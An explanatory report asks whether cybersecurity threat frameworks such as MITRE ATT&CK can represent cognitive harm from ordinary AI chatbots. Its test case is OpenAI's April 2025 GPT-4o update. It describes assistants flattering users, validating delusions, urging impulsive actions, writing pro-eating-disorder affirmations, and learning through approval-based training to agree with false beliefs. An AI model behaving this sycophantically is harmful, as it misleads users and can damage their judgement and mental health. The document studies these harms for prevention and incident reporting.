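# Can cybersecurity threat frameworks represent cognitive harm from ordinary AI products?

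## Threats, accidents and cognitive harm

A cybersecurity threat framework catalogues attackers' actions by the goal each one serves. The best known is MITRE ATT&CK, the American non-profit MITRE's public list of methods for breaking into computer networks. MITRE ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems, and DISARM covers influence operations, which are organised campaigns to sway what people believe. All three use much the same vocabulary. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage, such as getting in or staying hidden. A technique is a way of reaching that goal, such as a fake login page. An adversary is a person or group that deliberately acts against the interests of a system's owner or users.

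Some harms from AI products have no adversary. An assistant such as ChatGPT can agree with a user's mistaken idea, reinforce a delusion, or leave the user unable to make decisions without it, while the product runs as released and the user enjoys the conversation. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that it acknowledged had made the assistant excessively flattering. Whether a catalogue of attacks can include such an event depends partly on terminology, which differs among security engineers, safety engineers and psychiatrists.

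### What a taxonomy is for

A taxonomy is an agreed set of categories. At its simplest, it gives people shared terms. Two hospitals, for example, can compare patients' falls only if both mean the same thing by a fall. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, argues that people need shared terms for AI failures to learn from them internationally and prevent repeats. Shared terms also let people count cases. A taxonomy can serve as a checklist too, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes risk taxonomies as a starting point for spotting the risks in a given application. Categories usually help people choose a response as well, such as calling the police after a burglary or checking the stairs after a fall.

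People rarely count incidents that have no category. For example, Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite research on American states whose laws exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification. Companies there did not report thefts in which the thief also took the encryption key, which made the encryption worthless. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole. Wei and Heim also reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical American industries and found that most safety reporting systems have no way to report rights violations.

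Psychological harm from chatbots has been in a similar position. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) relied on accounts that a support group had collected through a form on its website, because no surveillance data existed. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a study of conversations from people who reported harm, argues that a vocabulary for psychological harm can help more of those affected come forward. Even harms that have labels can be left out of summaries if they are rare. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) charts the harms in the OECD's incident records but omits every label with a share of 0.5% or less. An "other" category is of limited help, because nobody can count the types of harm in it without first creating categories for them.

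### Threat, vulnerability, hazard, accident, incident

For example, a burglar trying door handles along the street is a threat to a block of flats. A front-door lock that no longer catches is a vulnerability, and a loose stair tread is a hazard. If a tenant steps on the tread and breaks a wrist, that is an accident. The fall and any burglary become incidents when the caretaker records them in the logbook.

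The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes accidents in its definition of "threat". Its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) defines a threat as any circumstance or event that could do harm through an information system, whether the source is a hostile attack, human error, equipment failure or a natural disaster. In the guide's example, a server could go offline because of an outside attack, a malicious administrator, an honest administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power cut. But the definition covers only harm that comes through unauthorised access, the destruction, disclosure or modification of information, or denial of service. A working chatbot can flatter a willing user without any of these happening.

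NIST defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a threat source could exploit. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, defines a hazard more broadly, as a condition that can result in a system producing harm. A loose stair tread, for example, can injure someone without anyone taking advantage of it, unlike a bad lock. The distinction is not absolute, since NIST allows that an accident can exploit a weakness too. Khlaaf adds that a threat can count as one type of hazard. Safety engineers prefer to assess risk from hazards because the path from any single failure to an accident is often hard to trace.

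"Incident" became the general term for AI partly because the alternatives fit poorly. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at a NIST workshop, Sean McGregor (2026) said that "accidents" leaves out intentional harm, while threats, vulnerabilities and hazards are "not event-y". McGregor heads the organisation behind the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. People still disagree about what counts as an incident. If someone stumbles but catches the handrail, Perset and Aranda class the near miss as a hazard, while Wei and Heim class it as an incident.

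### What cognitive harm covers

Cognitive harm is damage to a person's beliefs, judgement, autonomy or mental health that comes through information or conversation. *Why we turn to AI systems*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), explains that lost attention, borrowed judgement and growing dependence affect how a person thinks before they show up as a mental health outcome, if they ever do. This is why the harm is called "cognitive". The term "cognitive harm" covers at least four conditions, which need separate names because a person can have one without the others.

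False belief is the simplest kind of cognitive harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. If an assistant leads that person to think the site is degraded scrubland, their belief is false even if they reason soundly from it. The study used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality. This figure measures only potential, because a transcript seldom shows what the user went on to believe.

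A conversation can impair a person's judgement even when they have every fact right, by pressing them to weigh those facts in a way that is not their own. The best experimental evidence concerns sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Across three experiments with 2,405 people, a single exchange with a flattering model left participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. In one of these experiments, first described in a preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own over eight rounds of chat. Those who got the flattering model rated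 themselves 25% more in the right than the comparison group, and were 10% less willing to make amends. Nobody could check who had actually been right, so the experiment shows that one short conversation shifted ordinary adults' confidence, but not that it led them into error.

Dependence is harder to identify as a harm, because relying on a tool is not in itself harmful. Sharma and colleagues note that someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but owns a satnav has lost a skill but nothing that matters to their autonomy. They see a problem when the person needs the lost skill to perceive accurately or act on their own values. Some of the Claude conversations seem to fit this description: users asked the assistant's permission for basic daily decisions. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the *International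 AI Safety Report* cites a professional example, in which clinicians' rate of detecting tumours in colonoscopies was 6% lower after several months of doing the procedure with AI assistance. Evidence on emotional dependence is thinner. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments said they would be more willing to return to the flattering model, which shows an intention rather than a habit.

Psychiatric injury means a new episode of illness or the worsening of an old one. Morrin and colleagues analysed 185 accounts, about half from users and half from people close to them. Clinically experienced raters judged that 102 described delusions, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the beliefs. Hospital admission, job loss and relationship breakdown were common, and four accounts described a death by suicide. These people chose to report harm and nobody verified their accounts, so the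 numbers can't be used to estimate how common such cases are or to establish whether the chatbot caused them. The raters also agreed only moderately on which accounts described a delusion. Distinguishing a delusion from a false belief depends on how firmly the person held the belief and whether they had tested it against reality, and brief accounts did not always include those details.

These harms are also hard to record because the injured person may not complain. Other people's accounts described loss of insight far more often than users' own accounts did, and Morrin and colleagues suggest that a person in the middle of a delusion may not recognise it. In milder cases, users can appear satisfied. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up at above-average rates to the conversations that the researchers had flagged.

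### Benign products and three kinds of case

A benign product is one that a company releases for a lawful purpose and that people use as offered, with no attacker and no intent to harm. "Benign" describes only these circumstances, so a benign product can still cause harm. Khlaaf argues that in safety engineering generally, a system can meet its specification exactly and still do damage, so showing that it works as intended does not show that it is safe.

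Chatbots figure in harm in three different ways, and McGregor sorts AI incidents along the same lines.

In a hijacking, the AI system is the target. McGregor's example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users goaded into posting racist, sexist and antisemitic messages on Twitter.

In misuse, the chatbot does what its user wants, and the victim is someone else. For example, a fraudster might use it to write messages that appear to come from a bank, or a campaigner might use it to write false stories about an election. Wei and Heim list a $25.6 million scam among the harms that general-purpose AI has contributed to.

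Cognitive harm from benign products always occurs without an attacker. The chatbot harms its user, who chose to use it, even though nobody tampered with it or wanted that outcome.

Writers usually divide such cases into security and safety, but they draw the line in two different places. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) draws it by intention, so that security deals with deliberate adversaries and safety with unintended failures. Khlaaf draws it by the direction of harm, so that security protects a system from its surroundings and safety protects the surroundings from the system. The two tests give different results for misuse, where someone intends harm but the harm flows outward from the system. McGregor proposes treating misuse as a security incident if the model was supposed to refuse the request. Both tests classify harm without an attacker as a safety issue.

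McGregor observes that companies already collaborate on security problems, whereas accident records are politically awkward to collect because they can also serve as evidence in product liability claims. One practical reason to try a security catalogue, then, is that companies could share information about any harm that fitted into it through existing channels. Khlaaf, however, argues that threat modelling, the practice of working out how an attacker might strike a system, is unsuited to measuring the harm a system does to others, and that a safety assessment can include threats as one kind of hazard. It does not follow that a threat framework can include other kinds of hazard.

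### Five questions to put to a framework

How well any one framework can hold a case of cognitive harm depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Does an entry require an actor with a goal? NIST describes attacks by the adversary's tactics and techniques, and assesses an adversary's capability, intent and targets. A power cut has no intent to assess. If a framework's columns are goals, a person recording a harm that nobody sought must either invent a goal or leave the event out. Philosophers and AI researchers also dispute whether influence without intent is manipulation in the first place.

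2. What is the unit recorded? It might be a step in an attack, a whole campaign, a weakness in a product, a dated event or a lasting condition. Cognitive harm is often slow. Among the accounts in Morrin and colleagues' data that gave a length of use, the median was 12 months, and CFG's *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* describes effects that look limited in one exchange and build up over time and across a population. Perset and Aranda define an incident as an event, a circumstance or a "series of events" partly so that small incidents can add up to a serious one.

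3. Where can the person recording it place the cause? Candidates include an outsider, the user, the model, the way the company trained it and the decision to release it. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated flattering answers as higher in quality. Developers train models partly on what users prefer, so those ratings can produce more flattery. A cause of that sort lies in the training process, and no single conversation contains it.

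4. Which harms can they name? Information security traditionally protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. The OECD definition reaches further and includes psychological harm under injury to health, so a psychotic episode has an obvious place in it. Someone who has merely become too sure of being right in a family quarrel does not. Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, argue that no agreed list of harms exists in cybersecurity, ethics or risk analysis, which leaves each framework's compilers to write their own.

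5. What response follows from an entry? *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) keeps intentional attacks apart from unintentional failures on the ground that threat modelling and quality assurance are different disciplines. The rules on secrecy differ too. Wei and Heim note that sharing details of a security vulnerability carries risks, while sharing details of a safety hazard is how others learn to avoid it. Security teams can often patch a flaw, whereas a safety problem in a model may not have a fix of that kind. A flattering assistant filed as a vulnerability could therefore reach a team looking for an intruder to shut out, under confidentiality rules that keep the news from other developers with the same problem.

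## A test case: the ChatGPT update of April 2025

In spring 2025, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI had released it in May 2024 and adjusted its personality several times since, but the late April update went badly enough that the company withdrew it within days. The case is a good test of threat frameworks because no attacker was involved and OpenAI published two accounts of its own mistakes. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* came out in the week of the withdrawal, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May. A later press investigation provides a partial check on both.

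### From release to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day. The update was supposed to make ChatGPT's default personality more intuitive, but by OpenAI's own description it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, gives a mild example. When a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Bloomberg reported a worse case, repeated in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and ChatGPT wrote them.

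By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's staff had concluded the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, because this was the quickest way to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

The restored version dated from late March, and it was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and The New York Times notes that the March version was one of them. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. The sycophancy therefore has no clear end date, even though the April release does. GPT-4o remained the default until August, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, a less validating model.

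### What changed in training and what the tests missed

OpenAI trains its assistants partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies.

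Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In its early assessment, the company said the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably increased the shift toward sycophancy. Employees told The New York Times that an automated tool OpenAI had used to judge whether people liked their conversations was another influence. The tool sometimes counted a chatbot's expressions of emotional closeness as a success. Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives measurements that separate these causes, so it remains unclear how much the thumbs data contributed.

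Before a release, OpenAI runs offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts, and A/B tests, which give the new version to a small number of users and compare their reactions with other users'. The offline results for the April update generally looked good. In the A/B tests, users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to return daily.

OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, and some of them were uneasy about this one. OpenAI writes that some testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. Three employees, however, told The New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI knew what kind of risk it was taking. In both accounts, managers gave the favourable numbers more weight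 than the testers' doubts.

None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI had safety evaluations that could block a launch, which it describes as mostly concerned with direct harms by a malicious user. They also covered some high-stakes topics, such as suicide. A model that was too agreeable with ordinary users could pass them.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that standard safety testing would also cover emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes one of the new tests, which checks the model's replies when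 a user shows signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. Psychiatrists and psychologists recruited by OpenAI compared replies to difficult conversations and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, but nobody measured whether users were better off as a result.

The commercial pressure also continued. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

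### How training on approval produces flattery

Training can make an assistant flattering even if everyone involved would prefer an honest one. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy.

Suppose a user wrongly believes that antibiotics cure colds and asks an assistant how many days to take them. Early in training, the model sometimes goes along with the belief and sometimes corrects it. People then compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. They choose mostly on quality, but because agreement is pleasant, they pick the correction slightly less often than they should. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices and scores new answers accordingly, so its scores include a small bonus for agreement. Further training then adjusts the assistant to give answers that score well. The bonus may be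 larger when the training data includes users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because the person rating the answer is the one whose idea the assistant has just praised.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a small bias among raters can grow. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this kind of training.) A standard way to turn people's choices into scores is to assume that the probability of a rater preferring answer $y$ to answer $y'$ depends on the difference between their scores, $r(y)$ and $r(y')$:

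$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

If raters pick the agreeing answer over the correction 60% of the time, the agreeing answer ends up with a score about 0.41 higher. Training then seeks high scores without moving too far from the original model. In the ideal case, the trained model gives each answer with a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is the probability that the original model would have given that answer, and $\beta$ is how hard the training pushes towards high scores. In this example, each extra unit of $\beta$ multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. A model that originally agreed with the false belief half the time will agree 60% of the time when $\beta$ is 1, 77% when it is 3 and 88% when it is 5. The raters' mild preference has become the model's habit.

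The example assumes that only agreement affects the score. In practice raters also reward accuracy, which raises the scores of corrections. Shapira and colleagues prove that, for a given prompt, training increases agreement with a false belief exactly when the agreeing answers have a higher average value of $e^{\beta r}$ than the corrections. Because that quantity grows exponentially with the score, a few flattering answers with very high scores can increase agreement even if corrections score better on average. The result also depends on how often the original model agreed with the false belief. A model that agreed only 1% of the time would still agree only about 7% of the time at the strongest setting in the example. In the researchers' computational experiments, scores that favoured agreement were common, and they shifted the model's behaviour in every set-up tested.

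There is good evidence that people reward agreement. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises an earlier analysis of Anthropic's preference data, which found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the result as a model that exploits quirks in its human evaluators rather than giving better answers.

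Users' own ratings can also miss false beliefs, because someone who has just acquired one has no reason to complain. In Anthropic's data on Claude, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief because of the assistant received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Conversations in which users had acted on the assistant's advice against their own values received far fewer, often because the users already regretted it.

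Training on approval does not always produce more harmful answers, though. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit answers that take over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to select among them. Stronger selection did not change the rate of harmful answers much. This fits OpenAI's explanation that one reward signal had limited sycophancy until other signals weakened its influence.

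### What OpenAI's investigators were looking for

OpenAI had a warning in March 2025, the month before the update. Altman and other leaders received a series of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way nobody else had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into the emails.

According to The New York Times, OpenAI already had an investigations team looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law requires, child exploitation material. It was not yet searching for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, and the company did not see how many disturbing conversations were taking place.

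Everything on the team's list involves a perpetrator, but when a user becomes delusional while chatting with an assistant, there may be nobody to investigate. The article doesn't establish that focusing on attackers caused this gap, and OpenAI later began searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm without needing a new theory of security. But the team's list and the tests that could block a launch both focused mainly on malicious people, and those tests didn't stop the April update.

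The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The newspaper did not attribute these cases to the April version alone, and some involved conversations that lasted weeks or months. Its account warrants some caution because it is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, although many of its sources spoke with OpenAI's approval.

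A good record of the April update should hold these facts:

1. OpenAI changed how it trained GPT-4o, including by adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs ratings, and released the result on 24 and 25 April 2025.
2. No attacker took part, and OpenAI's own rules discouraged sycophancy.
3. The assistant flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.
4. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and they were using it as OpenAI offered it.
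5. OpenAI acknowledged risks to mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour, but its two accounts identify no injured person.
6. Offline and A/B tests looked good, no release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched despite some expert testers' doubts.
7. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April and began a rollback on 28 April, to a version that was also sycophantic.

### How often signs of harm appear

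The April update lasted only a few days, but signs of distress and dependence appear in conversations with other models too. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two.

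The estimates are rough. OpenAI warns that they may change substantially as its methods improve, and that detecting rare conditions produces many false alarms. If one user in 10,000 has a condition and a test wrongly flags one healthy person in 1,000, the test will flag about ten healthy people for every person who has it. The estimates also date from after GPT-5's release, so they don't show what GPT-4o's users were going through in April.

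The estimates establish that a sycophantic reply could be dangerous in a great many ChatGPT conversations, but not that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Some people become psychotic or suicidal for reasons unrelated to chatbots, and some of them will talk to one about it. To detect an effect, researchers would need to know how often the same signs appear among similar people who don't use ChatGPT, or who use a different version of it.

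Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude looked at both the assistant's behavior in such conversations and the user's state. The 1.5 million conversations came from one week in December 2025. One automated classifier removed plainly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical tasks, and a second rated the rest for severity. Conversations with severe potential for reality distortion, such as those in which Claude had confirmed a delusion, made up 0.076% of the total. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 like these.

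About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some form of what the researchers call disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. The term covers distorted beliefs, value judgements adopted from the AI, and actions that do not reflect the user's own values. When Claude may have distorted a user's beliefs, it usually did so by endorsing what the user already thought, and rarely by making things up. Users mostly sought this validation and built on it, and the distortion grew over the course of most of these conversations.

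In some conversations, the researchers found evidence of actual effects as well as potential ones. Users appeared to have adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. The researchers think these rates are probably a lower bound, because people often don't return to a chat to report what happened next.

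The study is limited to one company's assistant, and it examines each conversation separately, so it cannot follow a person over months. The classifier's ratings were within one severity level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that still leaves room for error on a four-level scale. The study also has no comparison group, so it cannot show how many of these users would have reached the same belief with the help of a friend or a search engine.

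In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase steepened around the time Anthropic released new models, but it was gradual, and the researchers do not attribute it to any particular model. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or the kind of person who leaves a rating may have changed.

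### What experiments show about cause

Experiments can separate a chatbot's effects from problems its users already had. In autumn 2024, OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks, as The New York Times reports. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. They then measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

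The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on average, whichever group they were in. The researchers did not control how much each person used it, so heavy use might have made people lonelier, or lonely people might have used it more. The trial is weak evidence against a harmful effect of voice or conversation topic. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial could not compare using it with not using it. It also provides no evidence about the effects of sycophancy, because the researchers did not vary how sycophantic the chatbot was.

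Cheng and colleagues did vary flattery, so their experiments are the best evidence here that it changes people's judgement. In one test of AI models, they used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average.

In two further experiments, the researchers asked 1,605 people to imagine themselves in one of four such disputes, in which GPT-4o had endorsed the person the forum condemned. Each participant read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the first experiment, approval made people rate themselves 62% more in the right and 28% less willing to repair the relationship. The second, with 801 new participants, showed the same pattern, with differences of 43% and 21%. Both effects were larger than in the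 live-chat experiment, where people discussed their own quarrels.

Telling people that the reply came from a human instead of an AI made no significant difference to either result. Neither did a warmer, more human-like tone, so making an assistant sound less friendly probably wouldn't solve the problem. Half of the participants who read the approving reply apologised or admitted fault in letters to the other person in the dispute, compared with three quarters of those who read the critical reply.

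Participants trusted the flattering assistant more. In the experiments that told participants the assistant was an AI and measured both trust and willingness to use it again, they rated its competence 6% to 8% higher and its integrity 6% to 9% higher, and were 13% more willing to use it again. Many described it as objective or fair when it had only repeated their own view. This weakens any reporting scheme that relies on users to notice a problem.

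Because the researchers assigned people to conditions at random, the difference between the groups can be attributed to the assistants' replies. But the comparison assistant criticised participants, and there was no neutral group, because people tended to interpret neutral replies as approval. The results therefore do not show how much flattery made people surer of themselves and how much criticism made them less sure. The participants were also Americans, and the researchers measured their intentions shortly after one exchange. The experiments do not show whether a flattering assistant damages real relationships over months, and they did not test whether one can cause psychosis or dependence.

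There is also experimental evidence that chatbots can help people. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders* reports on a randomised trial at Dartmouth College with 210 participants, in which a therapy chatbot reduced symptoms of all three conditions. According to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), the comparison group was on a waiting list, so the trial does not show whether the chatbot works better than other forms of attention. The chatbot's designers wanted it to use evidence-based techniques, and they note that nobody has trained or evaluated existing companion chatbots to treat clinical symptoms. The results can't be applied to ChatGPT, but they make it hard to treat an emotional conversation with an AI as a harm in itself.

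## MITRE ATT&CK: behaviour defined by an attacker's goal

MITRE started ATT&CK in 2013 for its own security exercises. *MITRE ATT&CK* (2018), the catalogue's design paper by Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, describes how one team imitated known hackers inside a closely monitored part of MITRE's network while another tried to spot them. Both teams needed the same names for what the hackers did. The first public version, in May 2015, had 96 techniques under nine tactics. Version 20, the current one, came out on 13 October 2026. Its main section, on company networks, has 227 techniques under 15 tactics, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026). Separate sections cover mobile devices and industrial control systems.

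### What goes into an entry

Suppose an intruder wants passwords. The tactic is Credential Access, and one technique for it is to copy login details out of the operating system. A sub-technique narrows this to one place, such as the memory of the Windows process that handles logins. A procedure is what a particular attacker did, for example the hacking group APT28 running the tool Mimikatz on that memory.

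MITRE links each technique to the groups and software that have used it, and to mitigations, which are measures that can stop it from working. It also describes how to detect the technique, usually from patterns in computer logs. Version 20 of ATT&CK lists 178 groups, 44 mitigations and 703 detection strategies for company networks.

Two ATT&CK entries can describe the same action and differ only in the attacker's goal. Strom and colleagues classify deleting files to hide evidence of a break-in as a way of evading defences, but deleting files to hurt the victim as Data Destruction, under the Impact tactic.

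MITRE applied the same principle in April 2026, when version 19 split the Defense Evasion tactic in two. Stealth covers hiding among normal activity, and Defense Impairment covers breaking security tools. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) describes the split as based on attacker intent. According to D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK is Deprecating a Tactic*, the reason given in a presentation on the change was that a tactic should be a goal, whereas attackers evade defences throughout an attack, whatever they are trying to achieve.

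MITRE also bases most techniques on public reports of real attacks, and each claim that a group used a technique should cite a source. It makes some exceptions, mainly for methods that security researchers have published and attackers are likely to copy. It does not base entries about attackers on leaked or classified material. Strom and colleagues tell analysts not to assume that an attacker used a technique unless a report states it or nothing else could explain what happened.

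### Trying to enter the April update

OpenAI's own accounts of the April 2025 ChatGPT update would provide good evidence for an ATT&CK entry, but the other parts of the entry are harder to fill.

| Part of an entry | What belongs there | What the April update offers |
|---|---|---|
| Tactic | An attacker's goal | No attacker; OpenAI wanted a more intuitive personality |
| Technique | An action that serves the goal | Flattering replies, after a change in training |
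| Procedure | An attacker's documented use of the technique | A documented release by the product's owner |
| Group | A named set of intruders | Nobody |
| Impact type | Loss of integrity or availability | Neither, in the sense ATT&CK uses |
| Mitigation | A security measure that blocks the technique | Tests for sycophancy before release |
| Detection | Signs of the technique in computer logs | The content of conversations, and testers' unease |

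Most of the 15 tactics are irrelevant because nobody broke into OpenAI's network, stole a password or moved from one machine to another. OpenAI's staff had permission to change the model, and users had permission to talk to it.

Impact is the closest fit. MITRE added it in 2019 because attackers were increasingly using ransomware and wiping disks, and the older tactics mainly described stealing information. Every Impact technique must be tagged either "Availability" or "Integrity". Availability doesn't fit the April case because ChatGPT stayed available throughout. Integrity is more plausible, since Strom and colleagues define an attack on integrity as one that manipulates the accuracy or completeness of information, and a flattering assistant can give inaccurate answers. But their example is an attacker changing a bank balance in a database, and MITRE ATT&CK defines the tactic as an attempt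 to manipulate, interrupt or destroy "your systems and data". In the April case, the user's opinion of their own idea may have become less accurate, but an opinion is neither a system nor data.

To complete the entry with OpenAI as the adversary, an analyst would have to invent a hostile intention that no source reports. The company had commercial goals, but ATT&CK has no tactic for making a product more popular.

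### People as a way into a system

People appear in ATT&CK usually because an attacker needs them to open something. MITRE ATT&CK's *Phishing* (2020), listed under the Initial Access tactic, describes messages that adversaries send "to gain access to victim systems". MITRE ATT&CK's *User Execution* (2018) covers people whom attackers trick into running harmful code. For example, the malware Lumma Stealer has spread through a fake version of the test that websites use to check that a visitor is human. The page tells the visitor to open a Windows command box, paste in some text and press Enter. The attacker needs the visitor to believe the test is real only for the few seconds it takes to run the command.

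*Social Engineering* (2026), a broader entry added to MITRE ATT&CK in April 2026, covers attackers who build trust, frighten people or create a sense of urgency, including through AI-generated voices. This comes closer to cognitive harm, since it describes pressure on a person's judgement. But the pressure has to lead to something like a password reset, a payment approval or the disclosure of sensitive information. The suggested detections all involve actions of this kind soon after a message or call, so they would not pick up a call that left an employee terrified but led to no action on a computer.

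Two entries, on phishing and financial theft, are partial exceptions. MITRE's examples of phishing include a group called VOID MANTICORE that emailed threats to victims, and fear may have been the whole purpose. MITRE ATT&CK's *Financial Theft* includes victims whom criminals deceive into sending money, so a false belief can lead directly to a loss without anyone breaking into a computer. The definition, reproduced in MITRE D3FEND's *Financial Theft*, mentions "pig butchering", a fraud in which someone gains a victim's trust, often over weeks, and then persuades them to put money into a fake investment. It describes the harm as a loss of availability, meaning that the victim no longer has the money. It does not include the damage to the victim's judgement or mental health, although for some victims that may last longer than the financial loss.

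### Could a technique do without an attacker?

ATT&CK arguably depends less on intent than its definitions suggest. Its techniques describe actions, many of which are ordinary. For example, support staff run the Windows command `ipconfig`, which displays a computer's network settings, when fixing a faulty connection. The command falls under an ATT&CK technique because intruders also run it to learn about the network they have entered. If MITRE can describe a usually innocent action, perhaps someone could keep the description and leave out the attacker. "Endorses a user's false belief" could then be a technique, with documented examples and ways to detect and prevent it.

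MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has studied innocent-looking actions with companies including Microsoft and Citigroup. Feffer, Cunningham and Sundar (2025), in *Ambiguous Techniques*, define an ambiguous technique as one whose observable characteristics are not enough to determine intent. They recommend three kinds of context for deciding whether an action is malicious:

- Peripheral context comes from outside the network, such as intelligence that a group is targeting hospitals.
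- Chain-level context comes from other techniques that appear before, after or alongside the action.
- Technique-level context comes from the action itself: who did it, what exactly they did, when, and where in the network.

An analyst can ignore a support technician running `ipconfig` at eleven in the morning while fixing a colleague's laptop. But if the same command comes from an accountant's login at three in the morning, and the login is then used to search shared folders on other machines, the analyst should investigate. Feffer and colleagues suggest two ways of combining such clues. An analyst who knows a particular attacker's methods can require a fixed set of steps that depend on one another before raising an alert. An analyst with only a general idea of what to expect can raise one when enough suspicious actions involve the same user or machine.

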